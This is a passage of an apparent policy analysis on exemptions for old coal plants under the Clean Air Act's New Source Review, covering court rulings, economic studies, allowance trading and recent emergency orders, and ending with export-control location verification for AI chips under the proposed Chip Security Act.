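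The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, suspended the rule before it took effect and struck it down in 2006. In *Big Win for Environmentalists in New York v. EPA* (2007), Rankin explains that the 20 percent cut-off violated the plain language of the Act. Congress had written "any physical change", and the court read "any" literally. Under the rule, a plant could have increased its pollution significantly without review, even though the law was intended to limit such increases. The older exemption for routine maintenance stayed in place, so owners and regulators resumed arguing over each project. Rankin calls the ruling a big win but doubts that it would do much for air quality.

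The Supreme Court dealt with a different part of the definition in 2007. Between 1988 and 2000, Duke Energy carried out 29 boiler repairs and replacements at eight coal plants. According to Legal Planet's *EPA's Return to Bush-Era Clean Air Act Reforms Sacrifices Agency's Duty*, the work extended the life of equipment first installed between 1940 and 1975 and let the plants run for more hours. Duke hadn't applied for permits, because the boilers emitted no more per hour than before. It argued that the EPA already used an hourly test under the New Source Performance Standards, and that Congress had defined "modification" the same way in both programmes. The Court still allowed the EPA to count yearly emissions for NSR.

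The choice of test matters a lot because both projects in the table above increase yearly emissions, but neither increases hourly emissions. An hourly test would have let Detroit Edison install its blades, but it would also have let Duke extend the lives of its boilers without adding controls. Most refurbishment restores a boiler to its earlier condition without enlarging it, so an hourly test would exempt most of the work that keeps old plants open.

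Just over a month after its victory, the EPA proposed to adopt the hourly test that it had opposed in court. It didn't finish the rule before the Obama administration took office. It tried again in 2018, as part of a plan that would have required coal plants to become more efficient, but left the change out of the final version. Legal Planet objected that upgraded plants would run more often and could emit more over the year, citing a study by the research institute Resources for the Future that found such a rebound. It also objected that the upgrades could extend the lives of plants with poor controls. At the time, more than 80 percent of coal plants had higher emission rates than NSR typically requires.

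### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The most important recent court decision concerns how owners add up emissions. The first Trump administration introduced a policy called project emissions accounting, which the EPA made into a rule in 2020. It lets an owner count decreases as well as increases in the first step of the test.

Suppose an increase is significant if it exceeds 40 tons a year. A project would add 60 tons at one boiler and remove 50 tons at another, and a separate project two years ago added 35 tons. If the first step counts only increases, the project adds 60 tons, which is significant, so the owner must go on to the second step. The total there is 60 − 50 + 35, or 45 tons, so the project needs a permit. If the first step also counts decreases, the project adds only 10 tons. The owner can then stop without needing a permit, and the 35 tons from the earlier project are never counted.

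The Biden administration proposed narrowing the rule in 2024. The second Trump administration withdrew that proposal, which allowed a lawsuit against the rule to go ahead, according to ALL4's *good news on new source review*. EDF's *Project Emissions Accounting* (2026) gives the challengers' view that the rule lets companies avoid review of projects that increase pollution, without the public or regulators knowing about them. The D.C. Circuit upheld the rule on 28 July 2026 (Liskow & Lewis, *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's NSR "Project Emissions Accounting" Rule*, 2026). According to Law360's summary, the court found the rule neither inconsistent with the Act nor arbitrary. Guillén's *DC Circuit upholds Pruitt-era EPA air permitting policy* (2026) reports that the court left room for lawsuits over particular projects. Those suits may be hard to bring if outsiders don't learn about the projects.

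The EPA has also made it cheaper to lose an exemption. Its 2024 carbon standards included a very expensive requirement, based on carbon capture, for existing coal units that undertook a large modification. Carbon capture separates carbon dioxide from a plant's exhaust and stores it. The agency repealed the requirement on 14 September 2026, according to an EPA fact sheet (2026), and proposed to repeal its remaining greenhouse gas standards for power plants. Owners who make a large modification may still need a scrubber.

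EPA's May 2026 proposal, *Begin Actual Construction in the New Source Review (NSR) Preconstruction Permitting Program*, would let owners build parts that emit no pollution before they have a permit, both at new plants and in major modifications at old ones. It follows an interpretation in a September 2025 EPA letter, according to Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker*. Data centers and energy projects could benefit, but Sidley's *EPA Proposal Could Reduce New Source Review-Related Delays for Major Construction Projects* (2026) notes that the requirements for polluting equipment would stay the same. The change would therefore shorten delays without reducing the cost of a scrubber, which the owner of an exempt coal plant has most reason to fear. ALL4's *Recent New Source Review Guidance Updates* warns that owners who start early can't use the money they have already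 spent as an argument for weaker controls.

Another rule, which took effect on 26 October 2026, concerns the separate permits that plants need to operate. In *Title V and the Public Health Role of Permit Plans* (2026), Johansson explains that an NSR permit that an agency has already issued now generally settles the plant's obligations for the purposes of its operating permit. That should make it harder to use an operating permit to reopen an old NSR decision.

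Meanwhile, the Energy Department has said it will spend up to $525 million on upgrading and building coal plants, and officials have issued emergency orders to keep some plants open past their planned retirement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump EPA Proposes Voiding Wastewater Limits for Coal Plants* (2026). Subsidies and weaker permit rules both make it easier to keep old plants running, so any closures or delays in the next few years will be weak evidence of the original exemption's effect.

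### Upgrades that owners avoid

The modification trigger was supposed to limit the old-plant effect, but it can cause a second distortion. If an upgrade might end a plant's exemption, the owner may decide against it even when it would save fuel or make the plant more reliable. Bushnell and Wolfram compare this to homeowners who, when remodelling an old house, hire unlicensed contractors or keep enough of the original structure to avoid meeting the building code for new houses.

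Suppose an upgrade costs K and saves S over the plant's remaining life. The chance that it ends the exemption is q, and the controls would then cost P. The owner goes ahead only if:

S > K + qP

Suppose the upgrade costs $10 million and saves $30 million in fuel, and the controls would cost $150 million, which is what they add to the price of a new plant in Hsu's example. If the exemption is safe, the upgrade is worth $20 million to the owner. But if the owner sees more than about a 13 percent chance of losing the exemption (20 divided by 150), the upgrade is not worth the risk. An unclear definition of "routine" can therefore discourage even projects that a court would have allowed. The size of the distortion also depends on the value of exempt status, which Lange and Linn estimated in a separate study.

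A stricter trigger makes it harder to extend a plant's life, which should lead owners to retire plants sooner, but it also gives them more reason to put off useful work in the meantime. With a looser trigger, plants are better maintained but stay open longer. A regulator can't avoid both problems while old plants remain exempt. Under a uniform rule, owners would need the pollution controls whether or not they upgraded, so upgrading would carry no extra penalty.

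Utilities and coal companies argued that the distortion was severe. The National Coal Council, which advises the Energy Department, called NSR "the greatest current barrier to increased efficiency at existing units". An association of utilities said every capital project would count as non-routine under the EPA's approach. The EPA partly agreed. In its 2002 report to the president, it found that NSR discouraged some efficiency improvements at existing plants when the controls would cost the company more than it would gain.

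### Factories in New York

An early test of these claims came from outside the power industry. *The Unintended Disincentive in the Clean Air Act* (List, McHone and Millimet, 2004), the study of New York factories that found little effect on closures, also examined more than 2,500 decisions about modifications. In most industries, setting off the trigger costs a factory more in a non-attainment area, so if owners were avoiding modifications to protect their exemptions, they should have avoided them most in those areas.

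Factories in non-attainment areas did make fewer modifications. Together with the result on closures, this fits the idea that the trigger discouraged investment without getting rid of old factories, which would be the worst combination for the environment. But non-attainment areas differ in other ways. Many are older industrial districts where companies might have invested less anyway, and factories in these areas also faced stricter state rules. The result also doesn't show whether the missing modifications would have made the factories cleaner, more productive or simply longer-lived.

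### Plants with and without scrubbers

Bushnell and Wolfram used the crackdown that began in 1998 to test the effect on coal plants. A plant that already had a scrubber had little to lose from the trigger, since industry estimates put the cost of a scrubber at more than six times that of the most expensive nitrogen oxide controls. The researchers therefore treated plants without scrubbers as at risk and compared them with plants that had scrubbers.

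Their 2006 draft covers spending at 329 plants from 1988 to 2004, and fuel use at nearly 900 generating units from 1996 to 2004. In simplified form, the equation is:

ln(I) = b₁ln(Q) + b₂(N × D) + b₃(N × A) + controls

I is the amount of an input, such as capital, maintenance or fuel, and Q is the electricity produced. N is 1 for a plant without a scrubber. D is 1 from 1998 to 2002, when enforcement was tougher, and A is 1 in the two years afterwards. The controls account for lasting differences between plants and for changes that affected the whole industry in a given year. If tougher enforcement made owners cut back on capital and maintenance, b₂ should be negative for those inputs, and if the neglected plants then wasted fuel, b₂ should be positive for fuel.

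The first results showed no drop in capital, but the comparison was unfair because plants with scrubbers were newer and larger, and their capital had been growing at a different rate even before 1998. The two groups had similar trends before 1998 only when the researchers left out the plants that had entered the national market for sulfur dioxide permits in 1995, which were among the dirtiest. In this smaller sample, capital at the plants without scrubbers fell behind after 1998 and caught up by 2004, after the administration had signalled that it would relax enforcement.

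The estimated drop was 6.1 percent, and it was statistically significant only after a further correction for plants producing less electricity while they are shut for major work. The data measure the total cost of each plant's land, buildings and machinery, accumulated over its life, although the draft describes the figure as a cut in capital spending. A 6.1 percent difference in that total would be about $30 million for a plant with a recorded cost of $500 million, and would mean a much larger percentage cut in what owners spent each year.

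Spending on operations and maintenance also seemed to fall by roughly as much, but nearly all of those estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The plants showed no sign of becoming less efficient, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out even a 1 percent increase in the fuel needed for each unit of electricity.

The published version, *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations* (2012), reaches much the same conclusion. Tougher enforcement reduced capital investment at vulnerable plants but had no discernible effect on other inputs or on emissions.

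### How much efficiency was lost

These results make the industry's claim look exaggerated, at least for the years when it complained most. Owners do seem to have postponed investment. But if the trigger had been the greatest barrier to efficiency, five years of strict enforcement would probably have left a visible gap between plants that had to worry about it and those that did not.

Five years may be too short a test. Much of a plant's equipment lasts for decades, and owners apparently made up for the lost investment soon afterwards. The trigger might also have discouraged upgrades ever since the late 1970s, in which case the damage could have been done before the study began. A comparison of the two groups in 1996 gives a rough check. After adjusting for age and size, Bushnell and Wolfram found that units with scrubbers used about 2.3 percent more fuel for each unit of electricity than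 units without them. Scrubbers themselves raise fuel use by around 2 percent, so avoiding upgrades doesn't appear to have made the units without them much less efficient. The two groups differed in other ways, though, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

Efficiency also matters less for some pollutants than for others. The Clean Air Task Force's *Scraping the Bottom of the Barrel for Power*, an environmental group's reply to the National Coal Council, argued that winning the EPA's existing cases against 13 companies would do roughly ten times as much for the environment as aggressive efficiency improvements at every coal plant in the country. The group was campaigning for enforcement, but the comparison is plausible for sulfur dioxide. An upgrade that saves 3 percent of a plant's fuel cuts its sulfur dioxide by about 3 percent if the plant runs the same hours, while a wet scrubber removes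 at least 80 percent. For carbon dioxide, efficiency improvements do more than scrubbers, which slightly increase the coal a plant burns.

Lower investment isn't necessarily a loss, either. Some of the postponed projects would have saved fuel, but others would mainly have kept an uncontrolled plant open longer, which the trigger was meant to discourage. The spending data don't separate the two kinds of project.

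### Cutting emissions to avoid a lawsuit

Keohane and colleagues studied whether owners had a different response to the crackdown, trying to make their plants less attractive targets for lawsuits. From late 1998, utilities knew that the EPA would probably sue but not which plants it would choose.

They began with 249 coal plants that had at least one unit built before 1971, and used each plant's history up to 1997 to estimate how likely the EPA was to sue over it. The EPA was more likely to sue over older plants, plants with large past investments or big increases in emissions, and plants owned by large companies. The chance of a suit rose by 1 percentage point for every additional 1,100 tons in a plant's biggest one-year increase in sulfur dioxide emissions. The harm each ton did to people nearby made no significant difference.

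The researchers then followed monthly emissions from 1996 to 2000, this time only at plants that had joined the sulfur dioxide permit market in its first phase. The main equation, again simplified, is:

ln(E) = c₁(p × T) + c₂(L × W) + c₃ln(G) + controls

E is the plant's sulfur dioxide emissions in a month, G is the electricity it generates, and p is the estimated chance of a lawsuit. T is 1 from October 1998 until the month before the plant was sued, or until the end of 2000 if it never was. L is 1 for plants that were sued, and W is 1 once the suit was public. The coefficient c₁ measures how much owners cut emissions in response to the threat of a lawsuit alone.

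Plants with a higher chance of being sued cut their emissions more. A 28-percentage-point increase in that chance (one standard deviation) was associated with a drop in emissions of about 10 percent. A plant that was almost certain to be sued cut its emissions by about a third. Plants that the EPA did sue emitted 18 percent less after the announcement than they had before October 1998. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a false, earlier date for the threat, the effect disappeared, as expected if the crackdown caused the cuts.

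The strategy seems to have worked for some owners. After accounting for each plant's history, the researchers found that the EPA was more likely to sue plants whose emissions had recently risen. This finding is less certain, because the plants most at risk of being sued also had the strongest reason to cut emissions, so the researchers had to use changes in each state's demand for electricity to separate the two effects.

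Bushnell and Wolfram found no discernible effect on emissions during the same crackdown, but they compared all plants without scrubbers to those with them, and most of the plants without scrubbers were never in much danger of a lawsuit. In the study by Keohane and colleagues, the large cuts came from a small group of plants at high risk of being sued. The typical plant had only a 7 percent chance of being sued and cut its emissions by a few percent, which would be hard to detect in a broader comparison.

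Owners made these cuts partly by switching to lower-sulfur coal, and probably also by running the threatened plants less. Neither required rebuilding anything, so owners could reduce the risk of a lawsuit without giving up the exemption.

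## What exempt status was worth, and how later rules reduced it

The owner of an exempt plant avoids paying for controls that a new plant needs. The value of exempt status is the sum of those avoided costs over the unit's remaining life, with costs in later years discounted. If a scrubber costs K to build and O a year to operate, the boiler has T years left and the interest rate is r, the value is:

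V = K + O × [1 − (1 + r)^−T] / r

Bialek and colleagues cite EPA estimates from 2003 for two boiler sizes. The table applies the formula to those estimates, assuming 7 percent interest and 20 more years of operation.

| Boiler | Cost to build a scrubber | Cost to operate it each year | Value of exempt status | Value per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megawatts | $25–150 million | $0.8–2.0 million | $33–171 million | $335–1,712 |
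| 650 megawatts | $65–162 million | $1.3–5.2 million | $79–217 million | $121–334 |

Scrubbers cost much less per kilowatt at large plants, so the exemption was worth most, relative to size, to the owners of small ones.

These figures are upper limits. An owner can also avoid the cost of a scrubber by closing the boiler, so the exemption is never worth more than the profit the boiler would still earn. Suppose the 650-megawatt boiler has only five years left and earns $10 million a year, which is worth $41 million today. A scrubber would cost at least $70 million over those five years, so without the exemption the owner would close the boiler. The exemption is therefore worth the $41 million in profit that the owner would lose by closing.

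Strict state limits also lower the value of exempt status, because an exempt plant then saves only the difference between the cost of meeting the state limits and the cost of meeting the federal standard.

### Exempt status as property

Hsu argues that owners treat exempt status as an asset and protect it like any other. He values it at $150 million or more for the 600-megawatt plant in his example. An owner with an asset that valuable will patch up an old plant for as long as possible and pay lawyers and lobbyists to defend the exemption, which helps explain why it was so hard to repeal. Hsu's "or more" is too strong for a plant near the end of its life, because the exemption can't be worth more than the plant's remaining profit.

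The owner can sell the plant with its exemption, but can't sell the exemption alone or move it to another plant, so an owner who wants to keep the exemption has to keep the boiler.

Court documents from the Duke Energy case, which Bialek and colleagues describe, show how much an owner might spend to keep exempt plants running. A company representative admitted that by the late 1980s some of Duke's exempt plants had deteriorated so badly that they were often or always out of service. Duke rebuilt parts of their boilers instead of scrapping the plants, in some cases for several times the original cost of the whole generating unit. Decades of inflation explain some of that difference, but few owners would spend so much on a plant they could cheaply replace.

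### What investors thought it was worth

*Bush v. Gore and the effect of New Source Review* (Lange and Linn, 2008) estimated part of this value from share prices. Before the 2000 presidential election, investors expected George W. Bush to interpret New Source Review more narrowly than Al Gore would, which would leave owners freer to repair old plants without losing their exemptions. The result stayed in doubt for five weeks, until the Supreme Court stopped the recount in Florida. If investors valued that freedom, shares in companies with many exempt boilers should have risen as a Bush presidency became more likely.

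A hypothetical example shows how to convert share prices into a value per boiler. A company worth $10 billion owns 20 exempt boilers, and Bush's chance of winning rises from 50 percent to 100 percent. If the company's shares rise 3.8 percent more than expected given the market's movement, it has gained $380 million. Investors had already priced in a 50 percent chance of a Bush win, so this gain is only half the difference between the company's value under Bush and its value under his opponent. The full difference is $760 million, or $38 million per boiler.

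Lange and Linn's actual estimate was also $38 million for the average boiler. This should be less than the full value of exempt status because it measures only the difference between expected enforcement under Bush and under Gore. Some exemptions would have survived under Gore, and Bush could not guarantee that all of them would last. If losing an exemption cost an owner $150 million, a $38 million gain would match a drop of about 25 percentage points in the chance of losing it. Some of the gain probably also came from cheaper repairs.

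Share prices responded to the candidates' policies in that election. *Are Policy Platforms Capitalized into Equity Prices?* examined 70 companies that stood to gain from one candidate or the other, and found that their shares moved with the odds in a betting market. It is harder to separate the effect of New Source Review from that of everything else Bush and Gore disagreed about, including other rules on power plants.

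Lange and Linn also estimated that the extra use of old boilers under Bush would add 980 million tons of carbon dioxide, 19 million tons of sulfur dioxide and 5.9 million tons of nitrogen oxide over the boilers' lifetimes, compared with generating the same electricity from gas. At their 1998 rate, the boilers that Bialek and colleagues studied would emit that much sulfur dioxide in less than four years. These are forecasts based on what investors expected in 2000, before the courts struck down the 20 percent rule and gas became cheap.

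### Allowances that outlast the boiler

In 1990 Congress gave the owners of old plants a different kind of privilege through the Acid Rain Program. The program capped total sulfur dioxide emissions from power plants, aiming to halve them from their 1980 level. Owners needed one allowance for each ton they emitted, and could buy, sell or save allowances. The program covered the largest and dirtiest plants from 1995 and nearly all sizeable ones from 2000.

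Existing plants got most of their allowances free. Schmalensee and Stavins (2019), in *Policy Evolution under the Clean Air Act*, explain that the government based each plant's share mainly on how much fuel it had burned from 1985 to 1987. Because those years had already passed, an owner couldn't get more allowances by running the plant harder. New plants got none free, though the EPA held back about 2.8 percent of allowances for a yearly auction so newcomers could buy some.

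Unlike an exemption for old plants, the free allowances did not depend on keeping the boiler. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Retired units exemption*, the owner of a permanently retired unit continues to receive them. Suppose a boiler earns *π* a year before paying for its emissions, emits *e* tons and receives *a* free allowances, each worth *p*. The owner earns *π* + *p*(*a* − *e*) by keeping it open and *pa* by closing it. Since the owner receives *pa* either way, the owner keeps the boiler only if *π* is greater than *pe*.

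An invented boiler earns $1 million a year, emits 10,000 tons and receives 8,000 allowances worth $150 each.

| Rule for free allowances | Owner's yearly income if the boiler stays open | Owner's yearly income if it closes | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| They continue after closure | $0.7 million | $1.2 million | Close |
| They end at closure | $0.7 million | Nothing | Keep open |

The boiler loses money once the owner counts the value of the allowances it uses. If closing it meant losing the free allowances, the owner would run it anyway. When the European Union's carbon market began in 2005, most member countries created this problem by taking free allowances away from plants that closed.

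Bialek and colleagues likewise conclude that the free sulfur dioxide allowances probably did not affect how long American boilers stayed open. Even so, Hsu counts only 10 retirements between 1990 and 2000 among the 263 coal plants that the allowance program covered first. Owners still had a reason to keep an old boiler, because replacing it would end its exemption from New Source Review.

The program worked well in other respects. Schmalensee and Stavins report that power plants' sulfur dioxide emissions fell by 36 percent between 1990 and 2004, while generation from coal rose by 25 percent. Estimates of its cost savings over conventional regulation range from 15 to 90 percent.

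Free allowances also made the program easier for owners to accept. *The Impact of the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990* found no noticeable drop in the shares of 35 companies that owned the first plants covered after President George H. W. Bush proposed the amendments in June 1989. But most of these companies charged regulated prices and could expect to pass some of the cost on to customers, so the free allowances may not fully explain why their shares held up.

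Under the cap, when an exempt boiler emitted another ton of sulfur dioxide, its owner used an allowance that another plant could have used. While the cap was binding, the exemption mostly changed where and when plants emitted sulfur dioxide, and had less effect on the national total. Lange and Linn's estimate of 19 million tons may therefore overstate the net increase, though their carbon dioxide figure doesn't have this problem. Bialek and colleagues' formula doesn't subtract the offsetting cuts at other plants either.

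### How far later rules closed the gap

An exemption matters less when other rules make old plants pay for their pollution too. Under sulfur trading, the gap in running costs between an old plant and a new one shrinks by:

p × (e_old − e_new)

Here p is the allowance price, and the terms in brackets are the tons each plant emits per MWh. A coal plant needs roughly 10 million BTU of heat for each MWh. If the coal gives off 4 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million BTU, the old plant, without a scrubber, emits 0.02 tons per MWh, and the new plant, with a scrubber that removes 90 percent, emits 0.002 tons. The old plant therefore needs 0.018 more allowances per MWh.

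Controls at a new coal plant cost an estimated $7.30 to $9.80 per MWh, so an allowance price of about $405 to $545 a ton would have cancelled the old plant's advantage. Bialek and colleagues report prices between one cent and $860 over the years they studied. At $860, the old plant would have paid about $15 more per MWh for allowances than the new one, but at $5 only 9 cents more. Prices were high enough to close the gap only briefly in the mid-2000s. If the old plant burned coal that emitted only 1 pound per million BTU, and the new plant removed 70 percent of that, even the highest price would have narrowed the gap by only $3 per MWh.

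Sulfur dioxide allowance prices rose in the mid-2000s partly because owners expected tighter limits. In 2005 the EPA issued the Clean Air Interstate Rule to reduce pollution that crosses state lines. The rule effectively required plants in many eastern states to use two allowances for each ton of sulfur dioxide from 2010, which would have doubled the cost of emitting a ton at any given allowance price. But a federal appeals court ruled in July 2008 that the EPA lacked the authority to change the Acid Rain Program in this way. In December the court let the rule stand while the agency wrote a new one. By 2010 the national allowance market had almost disappeared.

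The replacement, the Cross-State Air Pollution Rule, took effect in 2015 and hardly narrowed the gap in sulfur dioxide costs. Its limits were so loose that 2015 emissions in most states in its stricter group were already below the limits planned for 2017. Allowances cost $1 to $5.

Two successive nitrogen oxide trading programs in the eastern states also covered old plants. Under them, emissions fell from about 1.9 million tons in 1990 to less than 500,000 in 2006. The programs made exempt plants pay for a second pollutant, but narrowed the gap only a little because nitrogen oxide controls cost much less than scrubbers.

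The mercury standards did more to narrow the gap. The 1990 amendments required the EPA to set technology standards for 189 toxic air pollutants, and in 2011 the agency issued standards for coal plants. Existing units had to limit emissions of mercury, other toxic metals and acid gases by April 2015, or by April 2016 with an extension. To meet the acid gas limit, many owners without scrubbers had to buy them, use a cheaper system that injects a powder into the exhaust, or close the plant. Equipment that removes acid gases also removes sulfur dioxide, so the exemption from New Source Review was worth much less to an owner who had to install controls anyway.

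Settlements of the lawsuits that began in 1999 closed most of the gap at the boilers they covered, by requiring modern controls, but did not directly affect other boilers. They could also increase a plant's total emissions if, as Hsu argues, owners keep plants running longer to protect their investment in new equipment. A device that removes a fraction g of a plant's emissions raises the total only if it multiplies the plant's remaining life by more than 1/(1 − g). A scrubber that removes 85 percent would have to make the remaining life almost seven times as long, while a device that removes 20 percent would only have to extend it by more than a quarter. Hsu therefore thinks that scrubbers are unlikely to raise sulfur dioxide emissions in the long run, but that less effective equipment could raise emissions of the pollutant it controls.

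### Cheap gas

Many coal plants closed between 2005 and 2015, as several of these rules were taking effect. But Linn and McCormack (2017), in *The Roles of Energy Markets and Environmental Regulation*, found that gas prices and electricity consumption explain nearly all of the fall in coal plants' profits and the retirements that followed. Their model of the electricity sector reproduces how units ran, what they emitted and when they closed, which let them change one cause at a time.

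Evidence from share prices points the same way. *Whither the Regulatory War on Coal* (2020) studied how investors reacted to major regulatory events under President Obama, after allowing for gas prices and the wider market, and found no systematic sign that they expected the new rules to hurt the coal industry. This evidence is weaker than the model because investors may have anticipated some of the rules, in which case prices would have moved earlier.

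Cheap gas reduces the value of an exemption even if no rule changes. It lowers the price a coal plant gets for its electricity, so the owner would lose less profit by closing. Once the plant loses money even without a scrubber, an exemption from buying one is worth nothing. The exemption stopped affecting operating hours after about 2010, but cheap gas could have caused this, so it doesn't prove that later rules had closed the cost gap.

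### Orders to keep coal plants open

Since May 2025, the Energy Department has used its emergency powers over the electricity supply, under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, to order some coal plants to stay available after their planned closing dates. The grid operators had not asked for these orders. Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026) lists plants in Washington, Indiana, Michigan and Colorado among those affected. By April 2026, the orders had delayed the retirement of at least 4.4 gigawatts of coal capacity, according to Power Magazine's *DOE Has Issued More Than 40 Section 202(c) Emergency Orders* (2026).

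The longest dispute concerns the J.H. Campbell plant in Michigan, which is 64 years old and was due to close in 2025. Utility Dive reports that its majority owner, Consumers Energy, spent $401 million keeping it available through March 2026 and earned $221 million selling its electricity. The company planned to recover the remaining $180 million from electricity customers in the region.

In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that the department had exceeded its authority at Campbell (PBS News, *Federal court rejects Trump administration order keeping Michigan coal plant open*, 2026). The court objected that the department's reading of "emergency" would invite frequent interventions and threaten the stability of the energy market (Howland, *Court rejects DOE 'emergency' order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*, 2026). The department asked the full court to rehear the case.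 On 13 November it issued a seventh order for the plant despite the ruling (Walton, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*, 2026).

A plant that is kept available may run very little. The Department of Energy ordered six power plants to delay retirement in 2025, and *How much electricity are 202(c) power plants producing?* (Howland, 2026) found that two of them generated nothing in the first quarter of 2026. By contrast, a unit at the Stanton plant in Florida generated 66,230 MWh in one week around a winter storm, according to *Energy Secretary Prevents Shutdown of Coal-Fired Power Generation in Florida* (Department of Energy, 2026). The same document announced an order to keep the unit available until the end of February 2027.

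According to the same announcement, the administration kept more than 17 gigawatts of coal capacity from going offline in 2025. The orders had held open only about a quarter of that amount by the following April, so most of the capacity probably belongs to owners who changed their own plans. They had several reasons to do so. Canary Media's *How much are Trump’s pro-coal policies costing us?* reports that nearly half of US coal plants benefit from federal handouts or pollution exemptions. *Defying court order, Energy Department again forces Michigan coal plant to stay* (Daly, 2026) describes a plan to spend nearly $700 million supporting coal plants and coal exports. Utilities also expect demand for electricity to grow quickly.

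According to *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector* (Taylor and Reolfi, 2026), coal retirements have slowed, but these policies haven't reversed the longer decline. Evans (2026) found in *Trump has overseen larger coal decline than any other US president* that more coal plants have closed under Trump than under any other president.

The delays these policies caused are not evidence for the old-plant effect. Campbell's owner had decided to close the plant despite any exemption, and the government stopped the closure. The order would have had the same effect if old and new plants had always faced identical standards. A researcher who counted Campbell as a plant that chose to stay open would overstate the effect of the exemption. One solution is to end each such plant's record on the date of its first order and treat its later retirement decision as unknown. Voluntary delays since 2025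 are harder to deal with, because subsidies, weaker rules and rising demand all came at about the same time.

### Three ways to end an exemption

A government can set a date on which the exemption expires. The mercury standards in effect did this for part of the cost gap. Even a distant date reduces the exemption's value. At 7 percent interest, an owner who must install a $100 million scrubber in ten years saves about $49 million compared with installing it now, roughly half of what a permanent exemption would save. The saving shrinks as the date approaches, and so does the incentive to avoid useful upgrades. With two years left, losing the exemption early would cost an owner only about $13 million.

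Owners can lobby to postpone a deadline, and the pressure to postpone it is greatest just before it takes effect. By then, a plant may seem too important to lose if nobody has prepared for its closure. A deadline also tends to produce a burst of closures, because owners of worn-out plants run them until the last exempt day.

Hsu prefers a charge on every ton of pollution, regardless of the plant's age. Regulators would then no longer need to distinguish old plants from new ones or routine repairs from major changes. An old plant that was clean could stay open.

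Congress has never put such a charge on power plants under the Clean Air Act. Schmalensee and Stavins say this is because the right rate is hard to choose and because companies dislike paying both to reduce their pollution and for the pollution that remains. A charge also does less to remove the old-plant effect if new plants still face stricter equipment rules, as they did under the Acid Rain Program. In the example of a plant with high-sulfur coal, a charge of $200 a ton would narrow the gap by $3.60 per MWh, at most half the cost of controls at a new plant.

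The third option is to give owners something they keep when the plant closes, such as a payment or a tradable right. This preserves some of the value they would otherwise lose, so they are less likely to oppose the change and have no reason to run a bad plant just to protect that value. The amount should depend on past records, as the Acid Rain allowances did, because a payment based on future use would reward owners for running old plants harder.

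This option can also allow pollution to continue after a plant closes. Hatfield's Ferry, a coal plant in Pennsylvania, shut down in 2013 but continued to receive smog-related allowances for five years, according to Gulf Times' *US Clean Air Act letting closed coal plants keep polluting for years* (2023). Its owner sold them to other plants, which could use them to emit more. The EPA later cut the period from five years to two, according to EHN's *How the Clean Air Act lets closed coal plants keep polluting*. The shorter period reduces the supply of allowances from closed plants, but an owner also gives up more by closing. A better solution would be to lower the total number of allowances and let owners keep their share after closure.

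Owners also have to trust that the right will hold its value. Changes to the sulfur dioxide rules wiped out about $3 billion worth of allowances that utilities held, according to Power Magazine's *The Pitfalls of Pollution Allowance Trading*. Owners who remember such a loss may ask for cash next time, or fight to keep the exemption.

Finally, the government has to verify that a retired unit has stopped running. Under the Acid Rain rules, a retired unit may not emit any sulfur dioxide or nitrogen oxides, and its owner must keep records for five years to prove that it is closed. To restart it, the owner must apply for a permit two years in advance. These rules are fairly easy to enforce for a coal plant, which can't be moved and is hard to run in secret.

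## Which AI chips a location rule would leave out

AI chips are much easier to move and hide than coal plants. Most of them are graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies install by the thousand in data centers to train and run AI systems. The American company Nvidia designs the most sought-after ones. The United States restricts exports of its most advanced chips to China, and smugglers evade the restrictions by sending chips through other countries.

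Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how chips are usually smuggled into China. A shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company then disappears. A shipment may hold anywhere from a handful of GPUs to 10,000. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the export rules but has too few resources to follow chips through so many companies and countries.

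In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. By December 2026 he had acknowledged at a Senate hearing that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

If officials could confirm where each exported chip was, they would know which ones to investigate. Supporters also argue that honest buyers would benefit, because a government with less reason to fear smuggling could approve larger and faster shipments to allied countries.

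### How officials can check where a chip is

A chip's location can be verified without electronics. An inspector can visit a data center and count the chips, or the owner can sign a statement that none are missing.

The best-known electronic method uses timed signals. A server at a known location sends a message to the chip, and the chip replies with cryptographic proof of its identity. Nothing travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

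d ≤ c × t / 2

Here d is the distance to the chip, t is the round-trip time, and c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away. It can't be in mainland China, because the nearest point there is roughly 2,000 kilometres from the server. Real signals travel more slowly than c and network equipment delays them further, so the chip is usually much closer than the limit.

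Officials learn much less from a slow reply, because the chip might be in China or the network might just be busy. The test can confirm that a chip is in the right region, but it can't prove on its own that someone has moved one.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to distinguish between nearby data centers. The method also can't show who is using a chip, so it would miss a Chinese company that rented computing time in Malaysia. Well-resourced adversaries could also tamper with the system to fake a chip's location.

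### The Chip Security Act in two versions

The main American proposal for location verification is the Chip Security Act. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga, Bill Foster and others introduced a matching bill in the House. The House bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before anyone exports them, re-exports them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country.

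Transfers within a country matter most for used chips. US export law defines such a transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country. A Malaysian company could keep running its old chips without location verification, but couldn't legally sell them to another Malaysian company until the chips had it. The sale would end the exemption, as a major modification does for an old coal plant.

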